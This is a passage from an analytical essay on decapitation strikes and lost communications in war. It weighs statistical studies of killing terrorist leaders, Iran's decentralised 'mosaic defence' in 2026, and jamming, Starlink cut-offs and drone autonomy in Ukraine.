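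CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre on air power, describes the Guards' 31 provincial commands, reportedly grouped under about ten regional headquarters. Each province has its own intelligence service and missiles and is supposed to be self-sufficient. Small Wars Journal adds that the commands can operate independently if they lose contact with higher command. The Guards apparently widened this predelegation shortly before the war. Senior sources told The Truth International, a small outlet, that the Guards had expected strikes on their leaders and had given more authority to officers two or three ranks below the top. A deputy defence minister said that each commander had also named successors.

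There are two other possible explanations. One is that the state could carry on whatever its missile units did, because Iran has had a constitution, ministries, a civil service and rules of succession since 1979. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an American analyst, told Iran International that the Islamic Republic "is not a one-bullet state", because Khamenei had spread authority across its institutions. The other is that enough communications survived for Tehran to keep giving orders, so the provinces seldom had to act alone.

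| Explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic defence | Provinces keep firing without orders, in small attacks that are not timed to fit together | Firing continued, with few missiles in each barrage |
| Deep institutions | Known rules decide who takes over, and the civil administration keeps working | An interim leadership of three, then a new supreme leader |
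| Surviving communications | Attacks fit together across the country, and the centre can change policy | Coordinated fire on several fronts, and a deal in June |

There is some evidence for each explanation, but none of it is decisive. Small barrages could mean that isolated provinces were firing what they had, that bombing had destroyed launchers, or that Tehran was rationing its missiles. Coordinated fire suggests that orders were getting through, but provinces could have coordinated some of it by following a timetable they had received before the war.

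The mosaic defence explanation is most convincing for the first few days, when the top leaders were dead and nobody had replaced them. The missile campaign was also easy to decentralise, like the scattered paratroopers' raids in Sicily, because an officer with a launcher and a list of air bases needs very little from headquarters. The German counter-offensive in Normandy, by contrast, needed several divisions to attack together, and the loss of one headquarters helped to stop it.

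Mosaic defence explains the later months less well. Provincial missile units cannot choose a supreme leader or negotiate with Washington, and it is not obvious how 31 commands acting on standing authority would all stop at once. To offer a ceasefire, Iran's negotiators had to expect the Guards to obey an order from the centre, which implies working links and an accepted chain of command. The Insider's *Managing chaos* argued in March that the regime was surviving without a hierarchical leadership, but only "for now". By August Mojtaba Khamenei was filling the vacancies in the old hierarchy, which suggests that Iran's leaders did not consider the wartime arrangement a good permanent system.

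Iran's attacks on Gulf countries left it diplomatically isolated, and the plan may have contributed to this. If local officers chose the targets themselves, the isolation resulted from a well-known danger of predelegation, and analysts had warned that mid-ranking officers might miscalculate. The command structure was not the cause if Tehran ordered the attacks.

Much of what outsiders know about mosaic defence comes from Iranian officials, who want enemies to believe that killing leaders is pointless. It is also unclear when power passed to junior ranks. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* presents the transfer as a response to the bombing, while The Truth International's sources said it came before. The timing matters because a force that can hand down authority during a bombardment must still have working communication links.

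### Maduro's removal

On 3 January 2026, eight weeks before the attack on Iran, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. She condemned the raid, but Venezuela did not fight back, and within weeks her government had released political prisoners and opened the oil industry further to foreign companies.

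The United States got much more of what it wanted here than it did in Iran, after removing one man and without paralysing the state. The ministries, the army, the police and the ruling party went on working under mostly the same people. This helped Washington, because Rodríguez could order a change of policy and expect officials to carry it out. Of Warden's two ways to impose a policy, Washington had used pressure on the leaders, though the leader who gave in was Rodríguez, the successor, who had just seen what could happen to a president who refused.

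Mosaic defence alone does not explain the contrast with Iran, because a Venezuelan government with self-sufficient provincial commands could still have chosen to make a deal. The two successors faced very different choices. Rodríguez could keep her government and most of her colleagues if she cooperated. Mojtaba Khamenei had lost his father and other relatives in the strike that wounded him, his country was under heavy bombardment, and the American president was talking of regime change. Iran also had missiles that could reach its enemies' bases and cities, while Venezuela had no comparable way to retaliate against the United States. Rodríguez may already have been more willing to bargain than Maduro while he was still in power. With only one case on each side, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered most.

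### What can be learned from single wars

None of these wars has a control group. Nobody can observe how Iran would have fared under the same bombing with Ali Khamenei alive, or how Panzer Group West would have fought if its headquarters had not been bombed on 10 June 1944. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Iraq, which Saddam Hussein ruled in both 1991 and 2003. He survived attacks on him or his communications in both wars, but his government fell only in 2003, when an army marched on Baghdad. This suggests that the ground invasion caused the collapse, although by then Iraq had also been through 12 years of sanctions and its army was weaker.

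The attackers also used several methods at once. In 1991 the coalition bombed power stations during the same days as telephone exchanges, partly to force communications onto back-up generators, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. The count of 850 strikes on leadership and communications also leaves out attacks on Iraq's second most important telephone exchange, because the planners filed it under air defence.

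Both sides also have reasons to misreport the effects of a strike. British officers said early in the 2003 war that a strike on Basra had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali", but American forces captured him alive that August. In May 2003 Vice President Dick Cheney said he thought the Mansur strike had got Saddam, and that Saddam had been seen "being dug out of the rubble". In March 2026 President Trump claimed to have achieved regime change in Iran. Governments under attack have the opposite incentive, to show that nothing important has broken, and a recorded speech or written statement is enough to suggest that a leader is in control.

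The best check is the defender's own records, which usually become available late or never. The U.S. Air Force survey had no Iraqi records, and according to one of its reports, the written record of Saddam's government might not be reliable even if it turned up. The dates for Panzer Group West are firm because the Allies were reading German signals at the time, and historians could later compare those signals with German accounts. Without such records, it may remain uncertain for decades who was commanding the Guards in April 2026.

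The reputation of these attacks also depends on which ones people remember. La Caine is well known because it worked, but the two attacks on the headquarters that took over from Panzer Group West failed and are obscure as a result. A planner who learned only from famous raids would expect far too much of the next one.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Iran war refutes the claim that killing a state's top leaders must paralyse its forces, and the attack on La Caine refutes the claim that attacks on headquarters never matter. Cases can also show how forces recover, including who took over from Panzer Group West and what the substitute headquarters could not do. But individual cases are not enough to estimate the odds that the next attack will succeed, because that requires a list of past attempts that includes the forgotten ones.

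## Statistics on killing or capturing the leaders of armed groups and states

Political scientists have compiled lists of armed-group leaders whom governments killed or captured, some with hundreds of entries. Researchers can use these lists to count how often a group collapsed afterwards. The counts can be misleading, though, because groups that lose their leaders differ in other ways from groups that don't.

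Suppose there are 100 armed groups, half of them weak and half strong. Over five years, 60% of the weak groups and 20% of the strong ones will collapse, whatever happens to their leaders. Police can infiltrate the weak groups more easily, so they capture the leaders of 40 weak groups and 10 strong ones.

| | Groups | Collapses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader captured | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| Leader still free | 50 | 14 | 28% |

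Capture seems to nearly double the chance of collapse, although in this example it has no effect. If the police had concentrated on the strong groups because they were more dangerous, the two rows would swap, and capture would seem to protect a group. Real governments target both weak and strong groups, so nobody can tell in advance which way this selection problem distorts the results.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as a group's size or the wealth of the state fighting it. They can also compare attacks that killed or captured a leader with attacks that the target escaped, assuming that only luck decided which attacks succeeded.

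### Collapse within two years, or a shorter life

In an influential 2009 study, the American political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which 96 terrorist groups lost leaders, according to *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership* (Rowlands and Kilberg, 2011). She counted a case as a success if the group then stayed inactive for two years. Jordan found that groups rarely collapsed, and she called decapitation "a misguided strategy". Young, small and non-religious groups were the most likely to collapse, and age, size and ideology all had statistically significant links to the outcome.

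This way of counting limits how high the measured success rate of decapitation can be. A group usually collapses only once, so even if all 96 groups had eventually collapsed after losing a leader, only about 32% of the 298 cases could have counted as successes. A group that loses three leaders and collapses after the third adds two failures and one success to the total.

In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Price studied how long 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008 survived. Nearly all of them had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal. His data include 204 killings and captures of top leaders. By the end of the period, 93 (71%) of the 131 groups that had lost a leader this way no longer existed, compared with 44 (58%) of the other 76.

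That comparison is biased against decapitation, because a group that lasts 30 years has many more chances to lose a leader than one that ends in its second year. Price therefore used survival analysis, which compares the risk of ending among groups that have reached the same age. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on whether he assumed the effect lasted one year, two years or the rest of the group's life. If 3% of comparable groups that had not lost a leader ended in a given year, about 11% to 20% of those that had lost one would end. Price reports that the effect is statistically significant, but the article gives no margins of error for the two ratios.

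In another version of the model, the effect shrinks over time:

risk ratio = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

The ratio starts at 8.8 and falls to 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after 20. Price says that decapitation may have no effect by then, presumably because the estimate is too uncertain to rule that out. When he advises governments to strike early, he treats *t* as the group's age, and only that reading supports the advice. Elsewhere he describes the effect as fading with each year after the group loses its leader.

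Price and Jordan could disagree about whether decapitation had worked against the same group. Of the 131 groups in Price's data that lost a leader, 40 ended within two years. By Jordan's test, decapitation failed against the other 91, but under Price's method, any of those groups ending sooner than they otherwise would have also counts in its favor.

Price and Jordan disagree about religious groups for a similar reason. In Price's data, 16 of the 36 religious groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with three of the 17 that had not lost one. He concluded that religious groups depend heavily on their leaders to interpret the cause. But 20 of the 36 were still active, which fits Jordan's view that religious groups are hard to destroy.

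Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, praised Price's work but argued that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the decline. This is a good objection to assuming that the effect lasts indefinitely, but Price still found a higher risk when he limited the effect to the year of the loss.

The selection problem is more serious in his study. He adjusted for a group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the state's wealth and form of government, but he had no direct measure of how hard the state was trying to defeat the group. A government that assigns 500 officers to pursue a group will probably catch its bomb-makers and couriers as well as its leader.

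Price's best check looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, because these deaths have little to do with police effort. Groups that lost leaders this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not. The estimate rests on fewer than 20 cases and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). It is also lower than any of Price's main estimates for killings and captures, so police pressure may account for some of the apparent effect of killing or capturing a leader. But a long illness gives a group time to prepare a successor, which would also lower the estimate.

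Jordan's later book, *Leadership Decapitation*, covers 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016. She found no statistically significant effect on groups' survival and no significant overall fall in their activity. The most active groups carried out more attacks after losing leaders. A moderate effect can still produce a non-significant result, but this result is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 3.6.

Jordan's book also measures how long groups survive, so a different definition of success cannot fully explain why its findings differ from Price's. A more likely reason is that the two studies define leaders differently. Texas National Security Review's *Jordan Book Review Roundtable* (2021) puts the number of groups in the book at 180, which means each lost about seven leaders on average. Price counted only top leaders and had about one loss per group. Many of Jordan's cases therefore probably involve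 deputies and commanders, whose loss should do less damage.

Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that once held large parts of Iraq and Syria, is one of Jordan's examples. An air strike killed Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, a senior commander, in August 2016, but the group still gained recruits and carried out attacks in the following months. It lost most of its territory, but Jordan doubts that the deaths of its leaders caused this. In 2025 it claimed 1,218 attacks, 85% of them in Africa, according to Zelin (2026). Judged by whether the group survived, a decade of killing its leaders has failed, though nobody knows how strong it would be if they had lived.

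### Comparing hits with misses

In 1916 American agents poisoned the coffee of Pancho Villa, a Mexican rebel leader. He reportedly drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill. Johnston uses this story in *Does Decapitation Work?* to argue that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. Governments choose when to attack a leader, often at a turning point in a war, but they don't fully control whether the attempt succeeds. If the result is close to random, researchers can measure the effect of removing a leader by comparing groups whose leaders were killed or captured with groups whose leaders escaped an attempt.

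Johnston collected data on 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leaders of insurgencies in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Governments succeeded 46 times. He compared the year of each success with the years in which every attempt failed.

| Outcome in the year of the attempt | After a hit, compared with a miss | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign ended | 27 percentage points more likely | 12 to 43 |
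| The government won | 32 percentage points more likely | 18 to 46 |
| Insurgent attacks | 52% fewer | 8% to 75% fewer |

The first two effects are large, since only about 9% of campaigns ended in an average year. They also changed little when Johnston adjusted for region and type of attempt. The estimate for attacks, which includes those adjustments, is much less stable. Johnston found no clear effect without them, and when he also adjusted for the number of attacks in the previous year, the estimated fall grew to 81%.

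Successful and failed attempts happened in countries with similar wealth, forms of government and terrain. The countries where governments succeeded tended to have larger populations, and 11 of the 46 successes were in India. This would bias the result if more populous countries also win more wars for other reasons.

Timing is a bigger worry, because some leaders are killed when their group is already losing. Johnston's list of successes includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers. The army killed him in May 2009 as it overran the last strip of land the Tigers held, so his death did not cause the war to end that year. Deaths like his may also explain why Johnston found a large effect for killing leaders (about 38 points) and almost none for capturing them, whereas Price found no reliable difference between the two.

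Jordan's review also objected that comparing successful attempts with failed ones covers only groups that governments tried to decapitate, so it cannot show whether trying was a good idea. A failed raid might help the insurgents by killing civilians, which would make successful attempts look good merely by comparison. Johnston had partly tested this by comparing years with attempts to similar years without any. Relative to years without attempts, campaigns were about 28 percentage points more likely to end after a successful attempt, while a failed one made almost no difference. But many of the years without attempts came from campaigns in which the government tried at other times, so they are not a sample of groups that governments never targeted.

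Johnston borrowed his design from *Hit or Miss?* (2009), in which the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, while killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect. Jones and Olken also found weaker evidence that a leader's death intensified small conflicts.

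Their results are evidence against the view that national leaders are interchangeable, but they do not measure whether an army can still coordinate after its leader is killed. Most of the attackers were not enemy states at war. A foreign government that kills an autocrat may unite the country behind his successor, so their average result is a poor guide to a case such as Ali Khamenei's killing in 2026.

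### Whether decentralised groups survive better

People often argue that a group without a strong centre is harder to destroy because it has no central leader to remove. Rowlands and Kilberg tested this with 249 terrorist groups that had each attempted at least ten attacks between 1970 and 2007. They sorted the groups into four forms and looked at how often groups of each form ended and how their attacks changed after they lost a leader.

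| Form | Example | Attacks after losing a leader |
|---|---|---|
| Market: scattered cells with no formal leadership | Earth Liberation Front | No clear change after a capture or killing |
| All-channel: a flat group whose members are all in contact | Weather Underground | 2.8 times as many in the year after a killing |
| Hub and spoke: a clear leader who relies on local commanders | al-Qaeda | Fewer after a capture, killing or exile, by almost 90% in some cases |
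| Bureaucracy: ranks, specialised jobs and rules | Palestine Liberation Organization | No clear change after a capture or exile |

Decentralised groups, which had a market or all-channel structure, were nearly five percentage points more likely to end in any given year than centralised ones. This is a big difference, since only about 4.5% of all the groups ended in an average year.

Loose groups may end sooner because their members are less committed or have less money. A group may also become loose because the police are already breaking it up, so a shorter life doesn't show that a flat structure makes a group fragile. The claim about missing heads concerns what happens after a group loses its leader, and Rowlands and Kilberg found no reliable link between losing a top leader and the end of the group, whatever its form.

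Their results on attacks fit the idea that structure matters, since hub-and-spoke groups were hit hardest. These groups rely on one person to coordinate them but have no established procedure for replacing that person. A bureaucracy also has a centre, but its members know who is next in line. The estimates are uncertain, however, because some rested on very few events once the researchers had split the sample by each group's form and how it lost its leader. One apparent link, between capturing a senior commander and the end of all-channel groups, came entirely from one Colombian group that disbanded in 2006.

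Jordan also argues that groups survive if they are bureaucratic, with a clear division of work and fixed procedures, if local people supply them with money and recruits, and if their ideology does not depend on one person to explain it. Her evidence that older and larger groups survive better fits this, since such groups are more likely to have developed rules. But that evidence is indirect, because age and size could help in other ways. Price also found that size made no difference.

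Price thought terrorist groups would rarely develop such rules, because written records help the police and a well-trained deputy is a potential rival. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, had prepared nobody to replace him when police captured him in 1992, and the group declined steeply. Jordan replied in her review that some groups accept the risk. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept the kind of records that a bureaucracy needs, even though those records could have led its enemies to its members.

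Jordan's case studies also suggested that groups that were already decentralised when they lost a leader coped better than groups that broke into cells because of the loss. Groups that break up this way have to learn to work without a centre while under attack, and Johnston argued that isolated cells would struggle to organise large operations.

Outsiders can also misjudge a group's structure. Before American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, many analysts believed al-Qaeda had become a loose movement that hardly needed him. Files from his house showed he was still closely involved in planning attacks. Al-Qaeda took about six weeks to name his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, as its leader, and later gained new affiliates.

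In *Introducing the Leadership for the Extreme and Dangerous for Innovative Results (LEADIR)*, Ligon, Logan and Harms (2025) describe a newer dataset on 280 terrorist groups and 295 of their leaders between 2008 and 2017. Researchers could use it to study how the effect of losing a leader depends on both the leader and the group. But it covers so few leaders per group that it probably has little information on how successors compare with the leaders they replaced.

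### When leaders lose control of their members

Members of an armed group often have different goals than their leaders. A leader may want to spare civilians to keep public support, while a young commander wants revenge, loot or a reputation. To control that commander, the leader has to send orders and punish disobedience, and doing either risks discovery. Leaders in Pakistan's tribal areas stopped using phones and skipped meetings to avoid American drones, and some were out of contact with their fighters for months. A successor may start with less authority and have even more reason to hide.

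In *The wane of command*, Rigterink (2021) tested whether killing armed group leaders in Pakistan led to more violence. She went through reports of 443 drone strikes between 2004 and 2015 and picked out 45 aimed at people whom a separate Stanford University project listed as leaders. Using a separate list guarded against officials' habit of calling people leaders after killing them. Fifteen strikes killed their target and 30 missed, often because the leader had already left or had not yet arrived.

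Hits were more common in later years, so in a simple comparison a general rise in terrorism could have looked like an effect of the strikes. Rigterink therefore compared each group with its own usual level of attacks and with other groups in the same month. Groups carried out 48% more attacks in the second month after a hit than after a miss, 70% more in the third and 53% more in the sixth. After a miss, they averaged seven attacks a month. The increases in the other months were not statistically significant, and she found no effect beyond the seventh month.

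The groups carried out more attacks, but the pattern of violence suggests that their leaders had lost control. Attacks on civilians rose, as did unclaimed attacks, which leaders may not have wanted. The increase was larger in groups that had relied on strong central control. New splinter groups also appeared, and members fought each other more often, though infighting was rare enough that a few incidents could explain the rise.

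Some of the evidence fits another explanation, that a new leader wanted to prove the group was still strong. Attacks that groups claimed also increased, as did attacks on military targets. Both explanations might apply to the same group, with the leader ordering some attacks and failing to prevent others.

The finding depends heavily on how Rigterink counted al-Qaeda, which suffered six of the 15 hits. She included attacks by its branches in Yemen, Iraq and North Africa, because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to direct them. Al-Qaeda's core and its South Asian branch carried out less than 3% of the attacks she counted as al-Qaeda's. When she left out the other branches, the effect disappeared. Her choice is defensible, but the branch in Iraq was already ignoring orders to stop beheading people, so it is doubtful that a strike in Pakistan could have removed much control over it.

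An academic study that Schneier (2015) quotes in *Understanding the Organizational Failures of Terrorist Organizations* also found that militant groups in the Middle East and North Africa were more likely to attack civilians if they lacked central leadership. In the Afghan-Pakistani border region, groups chose their targets less carefully after drone strikes had weakened their leadership. The researchers also concluded that pressure on the leaders of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, had freed junior members to attack civilians, as they already wanted to.

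Johnston's finding of fewer attacks after a hit does not necessarily contradict Rigterink's. He counted attacks over a whole year in many insurgencies, some of which ended that year, while she followed a few surviving groups month by month. Results also depend on where attacks are counted. Earlier studies of drone strikes in Pakistan generally found that violence fell in the tribal areas where the missiles landed, but Rigterink counted a group's attacks anywhere in the world.

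## Jamming and lost communications in the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's communications every day since the invasion of February 2022. They usually jam radio signals, but hackers and a satellite company have also cut off many users at once. In all these cases the commanders were still alive and in charge, so the war provides evidence about the effects of lost communications that studies of leaders' deaths cannot.

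### How a jammer overpowers a signal

A radio receiver picks up everything on its frequency. If a jammer's noise arrives much more strongly than the wanted signal, the receiver can't make out the message. What matters is the strength of each at the receiver, and in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance from its transmitter:

noise-to-signal ratio = (jammer's power ÷ sender's power) × (sender's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

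Suppose a pilot steers a small drone from 5 km away with a 1-watt transmitter. The drone is 250 metres from a tank that carries a 10-watt jammer.

(10 ÷ 1) × (5,000 ÷ 250)² = 10 × 400 = 4,000

The noise at the drone is 4,000 times as strong as the pilot's signal, so the pilot loses control. But the tank's crew may not know which frequency the pilot is using. If they spread the jammer's power over 100 channels, only 0.1 watts goes into the pilot's channel, and the ratio drops to 40. If the drone's antenna also picks up signals from behind 100 times as well as signals from in front, the ratio drops to 0.4. Assuming the link fails once the noise matches the signal, the pilot then keeps control until the drone is about 160 metres from the tank. At 100 km/h, the drone is then about six seconds from the tank.

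The pilot's video is harder to jam from the tank, because the receiver is beside the pilot, 5 km away. With a 1-watt video transmitter on the drone, the ratio at the receiver is only 10. Satellite navigation is much easier to jam. Its signals travel about 20,000 km, so a small transmitter a few kilometres away can drown them out.

Jamming also harms the side that does it. Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, spent time with Ukrainian units to study their attacks. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that jammers interfere with friendly drones and radios, so even platoons have to agree on who jams what and when. The best units jam heavily just before and during an assault, when they rely more on unguided artillery shells, which need no signal. Soviet planners planned a similar use for radio-electronic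 combat. Jamming equipment also attracts attacks. Russia's Rubicon units hunt it, along with Ukrainian drone operators, according to RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*.

### The Viasat attack

The war's first big loss of communications came from a cyber attack rather than jamming. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, hackers disabled modems that used KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat. CFR's *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and says it used a wiper, a program that erases data. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. All of them used one consumer section of the network, and most KA-SAT users noticed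 nothing.

The Viasat attack's effect on Ukrainian coordination is hard to establish. CFR lists a loss of military communications at the start of the war, but does not name a unit that missed an order. Ukraine's army still stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv, so the attack caused a pause in coordination at most. It was also hard to repeat. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Reuters report of 30 March that Viasat was fending off further attempts.

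Ukraine replaced the lost network with Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and came to depend on it far more heavily than it had on the first. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) recounts that the first terminals arrived four days after the attack. By December 2023 around 47,000 were operating in the country. Units used them to share live drone video, direct artillery and connect command posts. One artilleryman said that with live video his crew could start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes.

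### How many weapons jamming stops

Most published figures are counts of weapons that failed to hit anything, and jamming is only one reason for such failures. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, interviewed soldiers and manufacturers about first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target by video. Its report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, puts the success rate of most missions with small, cheap FPV drones at only 10 to 15%.

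A Russian anti-drone unit gave almost the same figure, telling the newspaper Izvestia that 90% of Ukraine's FPV drones missed their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*. The headline attributes the misses to jamming ("EW" is electronic warfare), but the article also mentions distance and hills that block the radio link. CSIS adds pilot error, bad weather and moving targets. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50% of the time, which suggests that lack of skill explains many of the failures, although good pilots may also be better at avoiding jammers.

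The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, used Ukrainian reports to track what share of Russia's long-range Shahed drones were "lost" to jamming before they reached their targets. The share rose to 45% over two months in late 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%*. The count includes decoys meant to distract air defences, so some of these losses mattered very little to Russia.

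Only about 10% of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reach their targets, according to a RUSI study cited in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, but guns and missiles account for some of the losses. The article describes jamming as a bigger problem for GMLRS, a satellite-guided rocket that Ukraine fires at targets near the front, where there are many jammers. Jamming can also become less effective when weapons are upgraded. In December 2026, Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* reported that researchers credited better satellite guidance for the improved accuracy of that year's strikes.

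Claims about hits should be treated as cautiously as claims about jamming. Watling reviewed Ukrainian intelligence assessments and found that drones had destroyed about half as many Russian artillery pieces as Ukraine's public claims suggested. Many of the other pieces in those claims were only damaged, and the Russians recovered and repaired them.

### Russian units without Starlink

Russian troops also came to rely on Starlink, using terminals from grey-market dealers. In late 2025 Rubicon began steering drones by satellite video against vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). In early February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX blocked all terminals in the area that were not on an approved list. It also made terminals cut out above a certain speed to stop drones from using them. *Russians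 cut off from the Starlink system* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, dates the cut-off to 5 February, while ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* dates it to 1 February. The dates may differ because SpaceX introduced the measures in stages.

A Russian soldier said in an intercepted message that "basically no one has internet at all", according to *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline*. The effects varied with a unit's distance from the front. Kitachayev (2026) collected accounts from analysts and Russian military bloggers a month after the Starlink shutdown in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*

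| Users | What they lost | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Command posts and rear bases | Live video from the front | Cables and fixed satellite dishes |
| Infantry at the front | A picture of what was happening on either side of them | Radio and Wi-Fi relays |
| Mobile drone crews | A way to share video in real time | Radio and Wi-Fi relays |
| Drones for medium and long ranges | Steering by satellite video | Mesh networks, in which each device passes on messages for the others |

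Russian forces relied mainly on traditional communications for several days. On 9 February Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. These were a poor substitute near the front because they need bigger antennas and more power, and are harder to hide. Wi-Fi relays needed antennas in high places, and Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked the people who put them up. A Russian military channel quoted by CEPA, another American think tank, complained about fibre-optic lines "that constantly get torn up".

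Radio had a different drawback, which was that the enemy could intercept it. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told Post (2026), in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio and that he could listen in. In 1991 American planners had hoped to force Iraqi officers onto the radio in the same way, but the Iraqis kept quiet. Staying silent is easier for an army in fixed positions than for a drone crew, which has to report a moving truck soon after spotting it.

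Ukrainian troops counterattacked in the same weeks. The Atlantic Council cites reports that they retook more than 200 square kilometres in the first five days, and that 12 Russian soldiers died from friendly fire after a terminal failed. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, recorded the advances but marked the territory as contested. According to ISW, Ukraine gained more ground than it lost in the last two weeks of February, for the first time since 2023.

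The lost links probably helped Ukraine, but the timing alone can't show by how much. In the week of the cut-off, Russian troops also captured the town of Shakhove after months of fighting and advanced towards Sloviansk, so it is clear that many units could still attack without Starlink. The Russian army performed worse for a while in some places, but its command did not collapse. At a televised meeting, a servicewoman told President Vladimir Putin that special communications were "functioning excellently". One pro-war blogger wrote that the front was destabilising but not collapsing, which fits the evidence better than her claim.

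Russia has since started to build a replacement. By October it was using its Rassvet satellites to steer drones over the front, although the network was small and partly broken (Kirichenko, 2026, *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying*).

### The speed limit reaches Ukraine

The speed limit had spared Ukrainian drones because they used Starshield, SpaceX's military service. On 14 October 2026 these drones also began to lose their connection above 160 km/h. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reported dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and cancelled missions.

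Oko Gora, a project that tracks the war from public sources, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the daily average for the previous month. One commander told reporters that his unit lost drones worth more than $1 million that night. Crews then began testing how fast they could fly without losing the link. The 71% figure covers only the first day, when the limit came as a surprise, so it doesn't measure how much of the drop in hits remained once crews had adjusted.

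The limit mattered most for tasks that need speed. ABC News' *Zelenskyy warns Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine's energy defenses* (2026) reported that the limits were hampering interceptor drones, which have to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026) describes an offensive that had retaken 277 square kilometres north of the town of Lyman. The drones that then had to hold the new line relied on Starshield and were subject to the limit.

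Accounts differ on who was responsible for the limits. Sources told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, while Musk denied imposing them. The limits ended on 24 October, but President Volodymyr Zelensky announced on 12 November that they were back. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that SpaceX denied this and blamed a technical issue, though two soldiers told her the limits were still in place.

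A portable Russian jammer protects an area about 200 to 300 metres in radius. A change to the Starshield settings affected drones along the whole front in one morning, without any jamming. The drones belonged to many separate units but shared a provider, so a single decision could make them fail together.

### Ways around a jammer

Changing frequency is the cheapest response, but it helps only until the jammer's crew finds the new frequency or buys equipment that covers more frequencies. A fibre-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it as it flies, replaces the radio link and gives the pilot a clear picture all the way to the target. But the pilot still has to stay in one place, and Watling notes that the enemy can find and attack pilots who use cables too. Couriers are also immune to jamming, but along much of this front they would have to cross a belt about 30 km deep in which drones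 attack individual soldiers.

Another solution is to make the drone fly the last part of the route by itself. CSIS describes how this works with VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system. The pilot flies towards the target and watches the signal's strength relative to the noise. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. Once the target comes into view, the pilot marks it, and the onboard computer steers the drone into it. The drone can lock on from outside the jammer's range, so losing contact near the target no longer matters much. A similar module from another company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100.

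According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80% and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. CSIS calls the higher hit rate a three- to fourfold improvement, but by its own figures the improvement could be anywhere from 3.5-fold to eightfold. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and with companies that sell drones and guidance systems, not from a controlled trial. A hit also meant landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

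The pilots Watling met in 2025 gave a very different account. One experienced commander said his pilots would never use automatic lock-on if they could keep the video feed, because lock-on made them much less effective against most targets. They did find it useful against drones, air defence systems and jammers' antennas, which have regular outlines.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose a pilot hits 50% of targets with a working link and none if jamming cuts the link on the final approach, while lock-on hits 30% either way. If jamming cuts the link on 20% of flights, the pilot hits 40% overall and lock-on makes things worse. If it cuts the link on 60% of flights, the pilot hits only 20% and lock-on is better. In principle, pilots would do best to fly manually and switch to lock-on only when they are about to lose the video feed, but they can't always tell when that will happen.

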